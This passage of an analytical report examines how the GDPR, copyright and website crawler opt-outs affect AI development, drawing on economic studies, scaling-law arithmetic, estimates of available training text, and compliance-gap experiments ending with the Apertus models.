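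Martin and von Grafenstein argue that a change in the ratio of storage to computing can't show that the GDPR acted as a tax on data, because the GDPR regulates the processing of data, which includes computing. They also find it odd that, in the version they reviewed, manufacturers cut their storage and computing most, since software and service firms presumably handle more personal data. They suggest the AI boom as an alternative explanation, because AI uses a lot of cloud capacity and American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated.

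The objection about processing casts doubt on the 22%. The AI boom explains the gap less well, because it should have raised America's computing faster than its storage, but Demirer and colleagues found a wider gap for storage. Some of the gap may well be due to the GDPR, although European demand for cloud services still quadrupled between 2018 and 2022.

These are also costs for ordinary firms, and the sample excludes multinationals. The model treats the law as a surcharge on each gigabyte, which cannot represent the loss to an AI developer that is barred from using a dataset at all. The calculation also leaves out the fixed costs of compliance and the value of products that firms did not invent.

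Frey and Presidente, in *The GDPR effect*, found larger losses in company accounts. Companies that sold to EU markets lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. An earlier version of this work, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), covered 61 countries and 34 industries. For a software firm that keeps €10 of every €100 in revenue as profit, a 0.62% rise in costs lowers profits by about 5.6%, so the two sets of results are closer than they look, at least for software.

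### Investment, apps and new products

Young companies depend on outside investors, who can put their money elsewhere. Martin and von Grafenstein summarise three papers on venture capital, including work by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. After May 2018, the number of deals per month in the EU fell by 22% to 25% relative to the United States and earlier trends, and the average deal shrank by up to 33.8%. Young companies and those that relied on data lost the most. The decline came mainly from American investors.

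Total venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so these are again losses relative to a faster-growing comparison group. The method may also exaggerate them. If an American fund backs a start-up in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe has one deal fewer and America has one more. The gap widens by two deals, although Europe has lost only one and the number of deals worldwide is unchanged.

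Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors found that about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Martin and von Grafenstein cite serious objections to blaming the GDPR. Google had changed its review process and was deliberately removing low-quality apps, Apple's store had no comparable loss, and Europe brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue. Developers with few European customers had little reason to give up an app because of European law. These findings are therefore weak evidence about the effects of privacy law, and weaker evidence about its effects on AI.

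Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer studied new products using a representative survey of German firms from 2018 to 2020, and ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms* summarises their results. About 35% of firms thought the GDPR had made innovation harder, and 5% thought it had made it easier. Among the firms that felt hampered, the share of turnover from products new to the market fell by 0.6 percentage points, while the share from products new only to the firm rose by 0.9 points. Martin and von Grafenstein give somewhat different figures for the same research, but in the same direction.

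The firms that said the GDPR had helped them moved even further towards small improvements. The share of their turnover from products new only to the firm rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the share from products new to the market fell by 1.5. ZEW suggests that firms had to alter existing products to comply, sometimes improved them in the process, and had less time for original ones. Martin and von Grafenstein are more sceptical about the improvements, because a customer database with a new deletion function may count as an incremental innovation in a survey even if no customer would pay extra for it. Overall, the firms' innovation output had not measurably fallen by 2020.

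Later surveys are much more negative about the GDPR. Since 2020, between 56% and 100% of the companies in the annual survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, have blamed it for innovation projects that failed or never began. In 2024, 52% said it obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier, although 44% of the same companies also said it gave them legal certainty. In ZEW's survey, a smaller share of firms said it hindered or prevented their use of AI, and that share rose from 13% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. These answers don't show whether the projects would have succeeded without the GDPR. But they suggest that the friction grew as more firms tried to use AI, which studies with data up to 2020 or 2021 would miss.

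### Why large firms may gain

Frey and colleagues found that the GDPR strengthened the position of established companies in AI patenting. Two reasons are the fixed cost of compliance and access to customers. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known company that had to ask its customers for consent again because of the GDPR. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 4.7% agreed to share their location and 3.5% agreed to let the company pass their data to third parties. A start-up without customers of its own depends on other companies for such data.

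A similar example comes from California, whose Consumer Privacy Act restricts trade in personal data. Martin and von Grafenstein report on research into firms that sell voice-controlled AI products. After the law passed, firms with large stores of their own data invested more and gained more in customer satisfaction and financial performance. The GDPR is stricter about access to data, so its effect on competition could be larger.

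Complying with the GDPR may even help some large firms adopt AI. In a sample of major American financial corporations, those with more business in Europe later invested more in machine learning. One explanation is that the GDPR forced them to find out what data they had and organize it, which they also needed to do for AI. But the sample included only eleven corporations, all of them rich and able to run their American operations under looser rules.

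The German survey does not fit this pattern neatly, because firms with more than 1,000 employees were especially likely to say that the GDPR had impeded innovation. These firms run more projects, so they are more likely to have at least one that the law hindered.

### The case that Europe lost nothing

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, reaches the opposite conclusion. It examines 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and finds that none of three big EU laws or programmes, including the GDPR, led to an absolute fall in patents. This is true, but economists who find that the GDPR did harm mostly claim that Europe grew more slowly than it would have otherwise.

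Tomić and Dragičević tested the GDPR's effect on patents in computer security and cryptography, not on AI. A privacy law might be expected to create demand for these technologies. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, patents in these fields grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. But the patents they call high-quality grew by 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States.

A patent counted as high-quality if its applicants came from more than one country or its inventors came from at least three. This favours Europe, because inventors from Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany would qualify, while inventors from California, Texas and New York would not. The faster growth in Europe may partly reflect more cooperation between neighbouring countries.

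Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a weighted mix of 70% United States and 30% Japan, which had followed a similar path before 2018. Afterwards, the share of privacy technology in patents was 4.6 percentage points lower in the EU than in the mix. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25), but it doesn't support the idea that the GDPR encouraged innovation.

Their figures for AI are more favorable to Europe. In the EU, patents in core AI methods were 98% higher in 2021 than the average for 2016–20, compared with 79% higher in the United States. European AI patenting had evidently not collapsed by the GDPR's third year. But the comparison covers only one year, and the 2016–20 average includes more than two years under the GDPR. If the law reduced patenting in those years, a recovery in 2021 would look like fast growth.

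### Other reasons for Europe's lag

Europe was far behind in digital research before the GDPR existed. Tomić and Dragičević found that business spending on research in digital services was only 15% to 18% of the American level throughout 2010–22, with no visible shift in 2018. They also tried to explain the wider gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of GDP, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023:

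| Factor | Share of the gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry mix (less high technology) | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap, so they are a rough guide to which factors matter most. The figure for regulation comes from an OECD index of product market regulation, which is not designed to measure privacy law. A country could have a strict data protection authority and still score well on this index, so the estimate gives little reason to think that the GDPR in particular was harmless.

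The table is about why Europe spends less on research than America, whereas the patent studies use difference-in-differences to examine why Europe grew more slowly after a certain date. Europe's capital markets were already fragmented in 2015, and a constant disadvantage drops out of a before-and-after comparison, so fragmentation is a rival explanation only if it began to matter more. This may well have happened in AI. A small research team could build a respectable image classifier in 2013, but building a competitive language model in 2023 required enough money to rent thousands of chips. Investors' reluctance to back large, risky companies therefore hurt Europe more in 2023 than in 2013, even if they had not become more reluctant.

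Energy prices probably became more important in the same way. Draghi's report estimated that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, a serious handicap for anyone running a large data centre. Electricity prices matter much less to someone patenting a new algorithm, so they can explain little of the slower patenting around 2018.

Another common explanation is that European talent ends up working for American companies. Tomić and Dragičević examined AI patents from 2018 to 2022 and found that European residents made up only 3% to 4% of the inventors on American-owned patents, while American residents made up 8% to 12% of the inventors on European-owned ones. But the records list where inventors live, not where they grew up or studied. A researcher who moved from Paris to San Francisco counts as an American resident, so these figures don't capture the emigration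 that people worry about.

### From European patents to the world's best models

Even a reliable estimate of lost patents would be weak evidence about the most capable AI models. A patent on a small change to a recommendation system counts as much as a patent on a new way to train neural networks. Developers also keep important methods secret or publish them without patenting them. A patent count would not include an openly released model such as Olmo 3.

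The data in these studies also predate the regulatory disputes over training on people's posts. Yoon and colleagues' data end in 2019, the German product survey in 2020, and the records used by Frey and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues in 2021. The GDPR may restrict AI more now that developers want text from the whole web, or less now that they can generate more of their own data. Studies of the years before 2022 cannot show which is true.

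David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The study measured the effects of losing access to a model that OpenAI had already trained, so it doesn't show what happens when an AI developer has less data to train on.

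A loss in Europe can also have little effect on the pace of progress worldwide. Suppose Europe accounts for a fifth of all useful work on AI and the GDPR cuts that by 10%, the high end of the patent estimates. Worldwide, useful work would then fall by 2%, or less if some of the people and money move to America. With Frey and colleagues' estimate of 1.1%, it would fall by about 0.2%. The effect could be larger if Europeans supplied ideas that developers elsewhere could not easily have found, but none of these studies tests that.

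Difference-in-differences can also understate the GDPR's effect. If the GDPR slowed American developers who serve Europeans as much as it slowed European firms, a comparison between the two groups would show no effect. Frey and colleagues can partly detect this because they compare companies by their exposure to EU markets as well as by where they are based. They found that firms based in the EU drove the change in AI patents, which suggests that foreign developers changed course much less, at least until 2021.

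## How much does a model lose when it has less data?

Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much worse a model gets when it is trained on less text. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many small models and use them to predict how a larger one will perform. Most of this work builds on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), for which a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. The largest had 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These experiments are too old and too small to describe a current frontier model, but researchers still start from the paper's formula.

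### The Chinchilla law

People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.95 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between seven equally likely tokens.
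- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens, each used once.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model being too small. A sets the scale of this term, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text, and B and β play the same roles for D.

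Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's older Gopher, which took about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined this advice and found that it holds up well.

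The constants in the formula are less secure. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of each point in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and that the paper had rounded β so much that the formula's predictions were noticeably off. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods agreed with the 20 that it used for Chinchilla. Epoch's refit gives about 20, which is a good reason to prefer it. It is still imprecise, with an estimate for B, for example, of 2,085 and a standard error of 1,293.

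### Half the tokens

Suppose a restriction leaves Chinchilla's developer with 700 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. In Epoch's refit, the original model has a size term of 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478, or 0.081, and a data term of 2,085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658, or 0.075. Adding the constant E (1.817) gives a loss of 1.974.

Halving D multiplies the data term by 2^0.3658, or 1.29, which raises that term to 0.097 and the loss by 0.022. To get back to 1.974, the developer has to reduce the size term by 0.022, to 0.060. This takes a model 2.4 times as large, with about 170 billion parameters. Since compute is proportional to N × D, and D has halved, the new training run needs only 1.2 times the original compute.

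The original constants give a less comfortable answer:

| | Original constants, as published | Original constants, unrounded | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss with 700 billion tokens | 1.972 | 1.952 | 1.996 |
| Model size that restores the loss | 4.9 times | 3.8 times | 2.4 times |
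| Compute that restores the loss | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| Delay at current growth in compute | 7 months | 5 months | 1.5 months |

The columns differ mainly because of the data term. With the published constants, it is about twice the model-size term, so Chinchilla already had too little text for its size, and halving that text raises the loss substantially. In the refit, the two terms are almost equal, and a developer near that balance can use a larger model to make up for most of the lost data. Training a model twice as large on half the data would take the same compute as the original and raise the loss by only 0.004.

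The delays in the last row are based on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows 2.5 times in about seven months and 1.2 times in about a month and a half, so a developer following the trend would reach the same loss that much later. But the delay happens only once, and capability could then rise as fast as before. The developer would also end up with a bigger model, which costs roughly 2.4 to 4.9 times as much to run per word. For a company with millions of users, that added running cost could easily matter more than the extra training compute.

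A larger model can't make up for every cut in its data. If the developer loses 90% of its tokens, the data term in the refit rises by 0.099, which is more than the entire size term of 0.081, so even an infinitely large model would have a higher loss than Chinchilla. The gap is larger with the published constants, where the data term rises by 0.148 and the size term is 0.083. Size alone could offset a cut of at most about 77% with the published constants and 87% in the refit, and getting close to either limit would take an impractically large model.

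These calculations probably overstate how well size can replace text. The Chinchilla law has separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that missing data raises loss by the same amount in small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that missing data raised loss more in larger models. Most of their models had far fewer tokens per parameter than Chinchilla, so the problem may be milder in this example. But the enlarged models in the table would have only two to four tokens per parameter, which approaches the conditions where the formula fails.

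### Repeating the same text

A developer that loses half its text can train on the remaining half twice. The Chinchilla law doesn't account for this, because it treats every token as new. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated tokens help. An 8.7-billion-parameter model had a loss only 0.5% higher when trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens than when trained for one pass over 178 billion. Further passes still helped, but the benefit faded quickly after about 16.

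They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ nearly equals the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of about 16 times U, however much compute the developer uses.

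By this formula, two passes over 700 billion tokens are worth 1.38 trillion new ones, so the developer in the example would get back almost everything it lost without a larger model or extra compute. Repetition could also make up for much of the 90% cut, since ten passes over 140 billion tokens are worth about 1.09 trillion new ones. But a model with 70 billion parameters is about ten times too large for 140 billion tokens by the usual ratio, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that excess parameters lose their value even faster than repeated tokens.

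### Training with plenty of compute and little text

With enough repetition, a model starts to overfit, which means it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula leaves out overfitting, so under it more passes over the data never make a model worse. Several later experiments either reduce overfitting or measure it.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this mostly by increasing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training to discourage memorisation. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. They then trained several models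 independently and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss as the two changes combined.

Much of this gain is available without training infinitely many models. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage. In another test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical web pages. Averaging the predictions of several versions trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens worked better than training one version in the standard way on all 73 billion, which the team counts as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. This second test is closer to what developers do, although it covers a narrow subject and starts from a model that had already learned from a large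 corpus.

Xu and colleagues looked for gains beyond those from strong weight decay. They hid random tokens in the input and trained the model to predict the next token both with and without the gaps. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but it took more compute.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an overfitting penalty to the formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repetitions, and N/U is the size of the model relative to its unique text. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%. Under the new law, a developer with scarce text should train a larger model for fewer passes than Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended.

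They tested this by using each law to choose a model size and number of passes through the data, given 500 million unique tokens and the same compute budget, and then training both models. Muennighoff and colleagues' law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and that model had a perplexity of 19.34. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, so lower is better. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model had a perplexity of 17.73. This is better evidence than a close fit to old results, because they used the laws to choose the models before seeing how those models performed.

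Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that R* falls as models get larger and as they have more text per parameter. Repetition therefore helps least where a frontier developer short of data would need it most. Extrapolating from their experiments, they estimate that four passes over the data are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should get fewer.

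Qin and colleagues' fitted law gives an R* of about 0.8 for the halved-data example, compared with Muennighoff and colleagues' 15. A second pass over the 700 billion tokens would then be worth 56% as much as new text instead of 97%, for an effective total of 1.09 trillion tokens. With Epoch's refit, this would still undo about two thirds of the rise in loss. After the 90% cut, however, ten passes would be worth only about 350 billion new tokens. These estimates extrapolate to a model more than 100 times larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained, so they are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that four passes over the same text always work as well as new text.

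All of these experiments are tiny by current standards:

| Work | Largest model | Unique tokens | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | Up to 178 billion | Four passes cost 0.5% in loss |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million in the main tests | 5.17 times less data with unlimited compute |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion (2.2 billion in one test) | 50 million to 6 billion | Too many passes do harm, and larger models overfit faster |
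| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 100 to 400 million | Hiding tokens is worth 1.3 times the data |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion | Repetition is worth less to larger models |

OpenAI disclosed "more than 10 trillion" tokens for GPT-6 Astra, at least 50,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used in their main tests. The largest run in the table, by Muennighoff and colleagues, took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much. Kim and colleagues predict that their gains will persist with more text, but this is also an extrapolation.

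The gains also don't necessarily help a restricted developer catch up, because a competitor with twice as much text can use weight decay and averaging too. These methods close the gap only if the competitor has so much text that it has no reason to spend compute on getting more out of each token.

### How much public text is there?

Whether developers have that much text depends on how much people have written and made public. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates this by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average page length. The result is a raw stock of around 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The paper puts Common Crawl, the archive that Olmo 3's developers started from, at 130 trillion.

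Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI assumed that only 10% to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates was good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly could make it worth up to five times as much. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets at the time had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold per year. The researchers projected that a single model would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute.

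Late 2026 falls within the range, but developers do not appear to have reached the limit. If a developer spent all of Grok 4's compute on pretraining, with 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 41 trillion tokens, or 14% of the effective stock. 5 × 10^28 FLOP is 100 times Grok 4's compute, an increase that takes just under three years if compute grows fivefold a year. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, this still points to 2028.

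The date could be earlier or later. Developers often overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that moderate overtraining would make the limit arrive about a year earlier. But modern developers also spend part of their compute on RL environments, which use very little web text, and this could delay the limit. Developers' disclosures are too vague to show which effect is larger.

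Running out of public text would not necessarily stop progress. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* warns that AI may be approaching a "structural ceiling" because of limited data. But Villalobos and colleagues themselves expected developers to get past the limit with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly concludes that finding enough data for models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest ones when it was written may be challenging, but that synthetic data and data such as images and video should make it possible.

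The estimate also includes the kind of text that privacy law protects most directly. Villalobos and colleagues think that social networks and similar platforms hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many again. Adding all of this to the public web would delay the limit by only a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. They expect the real benefit to be smaller, since much of the text is of low quality and rival companies each hold part of it. They also call training on it a grave violation of users' privacy. On this estimate, even if privacy law kept every private message out of training, developers would lose at most about 18 months of growth in pretraining data.

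### When a restriction binds

Training is compute-bound when more compute would still improve the model with the text available, and data-bound when only new text would help much. Qin and colleagues count training as data-bound once further repeating or rewriting the available text no longer helps. They add a model-bound case, in which the model is too small to benefit from either more text or more compute.

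A developer with little compute and plenty of spare text loses little from a restriction, because it can use other text of similar quality. At Grok 4's scale, a compute-optimal run needs about 41 trillion tokens, and one with the moderate overtraining that Villalobos and colleagues describe needs about 91 trillion. If a worldwide restriction removed half of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, the remaining 150 trillion would be enough for either run, but removing 90% would leave only 30 trillion, which is too few for either.

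After two more years of fivefold growth, the compute-optimal run would need about 204 trillion tokens, which the full stock could still supply but half of it could not. Halving the stock would make developers reach the limit about ten months sooner, whether datasets keep growing at their historical rate or compute keeps growing at its current rate. After that, they would have to rely more on repetition, larger models and substitutes for human text, all of which work less well the more they are used. Xu and colleagues found that missing data hurts large models more, which suggests that the same restriction would do more harm to performance as models grow.

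The stock may also be smaller than the central estimate. If it is 100 trillion tokens, the low end of Epoch's interval, an overtrained run at Grok 4's scale would already use nearly all of it, and a restriction that removed half would limit such a run now. A developer that can afford to crawl and clean only part of the web would run out of data sooner than these totals suggest.

Many restrictions make text more expensive but not unavailable. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) fits a scaling law that includes the price of data. When data is free, the best choice of corpus size and number of passes is the same as under the Chinchilla law. As data becomes more expensive, the best choice shifts towards a smaller corpus and more passes over it. A per-token licence fee would therefore cost a developer less than the fee times the number of tokens it had planned to buy, because it would buy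 fewer tokens and train on each one more times.

A training set can also lack one kind of text even when its total is large. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers training sets in which one kind of text is plentiful and others are very scarce, as when a developer adds a small language or a specialist subject to general web text. Posts from the patients' forum in Lyon would not visibly change a total of 41 trillion tokens. But if few other sources describe how a drug affects people in daily life, losing such forums could make a model worse at answering questions about side effects long before text runs short overall.

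## How well do models do without restricted data?

OpenAI has told two governments that its models depend on copyrighted material, but it made a different claim each time. It told a House of Lords committee in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It said that copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code, and that a model trained only on century-old books and drawings would not meet people's needs.

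This is nearly true by definition. A newspaper article is still under copyright after OpenAI buys a licence for it, and so is a blog post whose author is happy for anyone to use it. The claim leaves open whether a developer could build a good model from text it has permission to use, or at least text whose owners have not objected.

The later claim, about competition, comes from a submission to the White House's science office by Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. He wrote that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American ones lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also complained that the EU's opt-outs make access to data less predictable, especially for small newcomers. The claim about competition is right only if the restricted data makes a large difference to the finished model, and the submission doesn't estimate that difference.

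### How much of the web is closing

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that feed the public training corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a token as restricted if its site fully blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and web archives. By this measure, about 1% of the tokens were restricted in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of the increase.

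The measure overstates the loss to any single developer. In C4's largest domains, 25.9% of tokens were on sites that blocked OpenAI, 13.3% on sites that blocked Anthropic, and 4.1% on sites that blocked Meta. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many site owners don't know the names of all the crawlers. About 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but did not block its actual crawler.

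Terms of service restrict far more text. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms limit crawling or AI use, and the estimates for the other two corpora were slightly above half, with wide margins of error. Most crawlers ignore these terms. If courts enforced them, the share of data lost would be closer to the half in the scaling-law example than to 5%.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), the newest broad survey, found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, in August and September 2025. The share was 25.2% among the top thousand sites and 34.2% among news outlets. It was 55.4% among outlets that a media-rating service considered highly factual and 3.7% among those it rated low for factual accuracy. The open part of the web may therefore be becoming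 a less reliable source of news, even if it remains enormous.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sampled FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. In the sample, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages whose domains barred Common Crawl from accessing them by August 2025. The sample covered only popular sites, which block crawlers more often, so the share for the whole corpus is probably lower. They found no decline in the educational quality of newly crawled text. The share of the parent corpus good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

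Restrictions may be further along for images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the 50 domains that contribute most to a set of captioned images. Among samples from domains whose robots.txt file mentioned GPTBot, 93.1% came from domains that barred the crawler completely.

A block is an imperfect measure of what a site's owner wants. *terms.txt* (2026) explains that robots.txt can allow or block a named crawler but cannot state a price or separate training from search indexing. Sites block GPTBot by name more often than any other AI crawler, and they also allow it by name most often. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. Developers that can pay can therefore still get some of the text that has disappeared from the open web.

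### Training with and without opted-out sites

The most direct test of how these blocks affect model performance comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) defines the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on a full corpus and an otherwise identical model trained on the same corpus without the sites that have opted out. A gap of zero means that respecting the opt-outs did not lower performance on the tests used.

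Researchers started with the FineWeb-Edu dataset and removed every page that was closed to AI crawlers by January 2025, even if it had been open when Common Crawl copied it. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens from the full dataset and the other on 100 billion tokens from the filtered one. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% and the model trained on the filtered one averaged 42.8%.

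The compliant model's small lead comes from one test, WinoGrande, on which it scored 57.5% and the model trained on the full corpus scored 52.2%. Without WinoGrande, the compliant model averages 41.1% and the full-corpus model 41.4%. The gap is close to zero either way, but some of these tests were too hard for such small models to be informative. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers per question, both models scored about 20%, the same as guessing.

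Both models also trained on the same number of tokens, and even the compliant corpus held far more text than either model used. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing particular sites, not the effect of running short of text, which the scaling laws describe.

To test what would happen if all news publishers opted out, Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news sites from the compliant corpus, which cut another 4% of its tokens. The model's average score was 42.6%. It also did no worse on questions about politics or about facts that change over time, where news should help most. Longpre and colleagues offer another reason why losing news may matter little to users. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens in C4's largest domains, but fewer than 1% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations were about news.

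The compliant model did do worse on two kinds of factual question: those based on tables and lists, and those written to trick a model into accepting a false statement. There was also a loss in medicine, which the team measured in a cheaper way. They took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and continued its training for another 100 billion, with or without the pages of the largest opted-out sites in one field:

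| Opted-out pages added at the end | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Public health and science facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Medicine | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6% | 45.6% |

Medical pages raised both scores, so a model trained without them is presumably slightly worse at medical questions. But PubMedQA's standard version has 500 questions, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points is eight more correct answers. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the same pages did not improve the PubMedQA score. The opted-out medical sites also contained about ten times as much text as the news sites (10 billion tokens against 1 billion), so an effect was more likely to show up for medicine than for news.

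The losses were so small partly because other sites republish restricted material. The team looked for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the compliant one, so about three quarters of the overlap remained after the newspaper's own site was removed. Some of the remaining pages were blogs that had copied whole articles. Other sites can also report the same facts in their own words, which no search for copied text would find.

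A larger model might lose more without restricted data. On four-choice questions about details from *New York Times* articles, the full-corpus model scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, both barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 89.8%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that small models have little capacity to absorb such details, and that their study could not properly test scientific reasoning either. A near-zero gap at 1.5 billion parameters is good evidence that opt-outs don't damage basic language ability, but much weaker evidence about specialist knowledge in a frontier model.

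### Apertus

Apertus is a larger-scale example of training that follows opt-outs. It is a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, also from EPFL and ETH Zurich, together with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. In January 2025, the team retrieved the robots.txt files of the largest English and non-English domains and applied them to web pages collected since 2013 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. The team treated a site's text as usable if it had no accessible robots.txt file, so a rule that required sites to opt in would have removed much more.

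The models were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Their scores before post-training are shown below with those of other open models. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and the factual average combines MMLU with tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

| Model | Language understanding, average | Factual knowledge, average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
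| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
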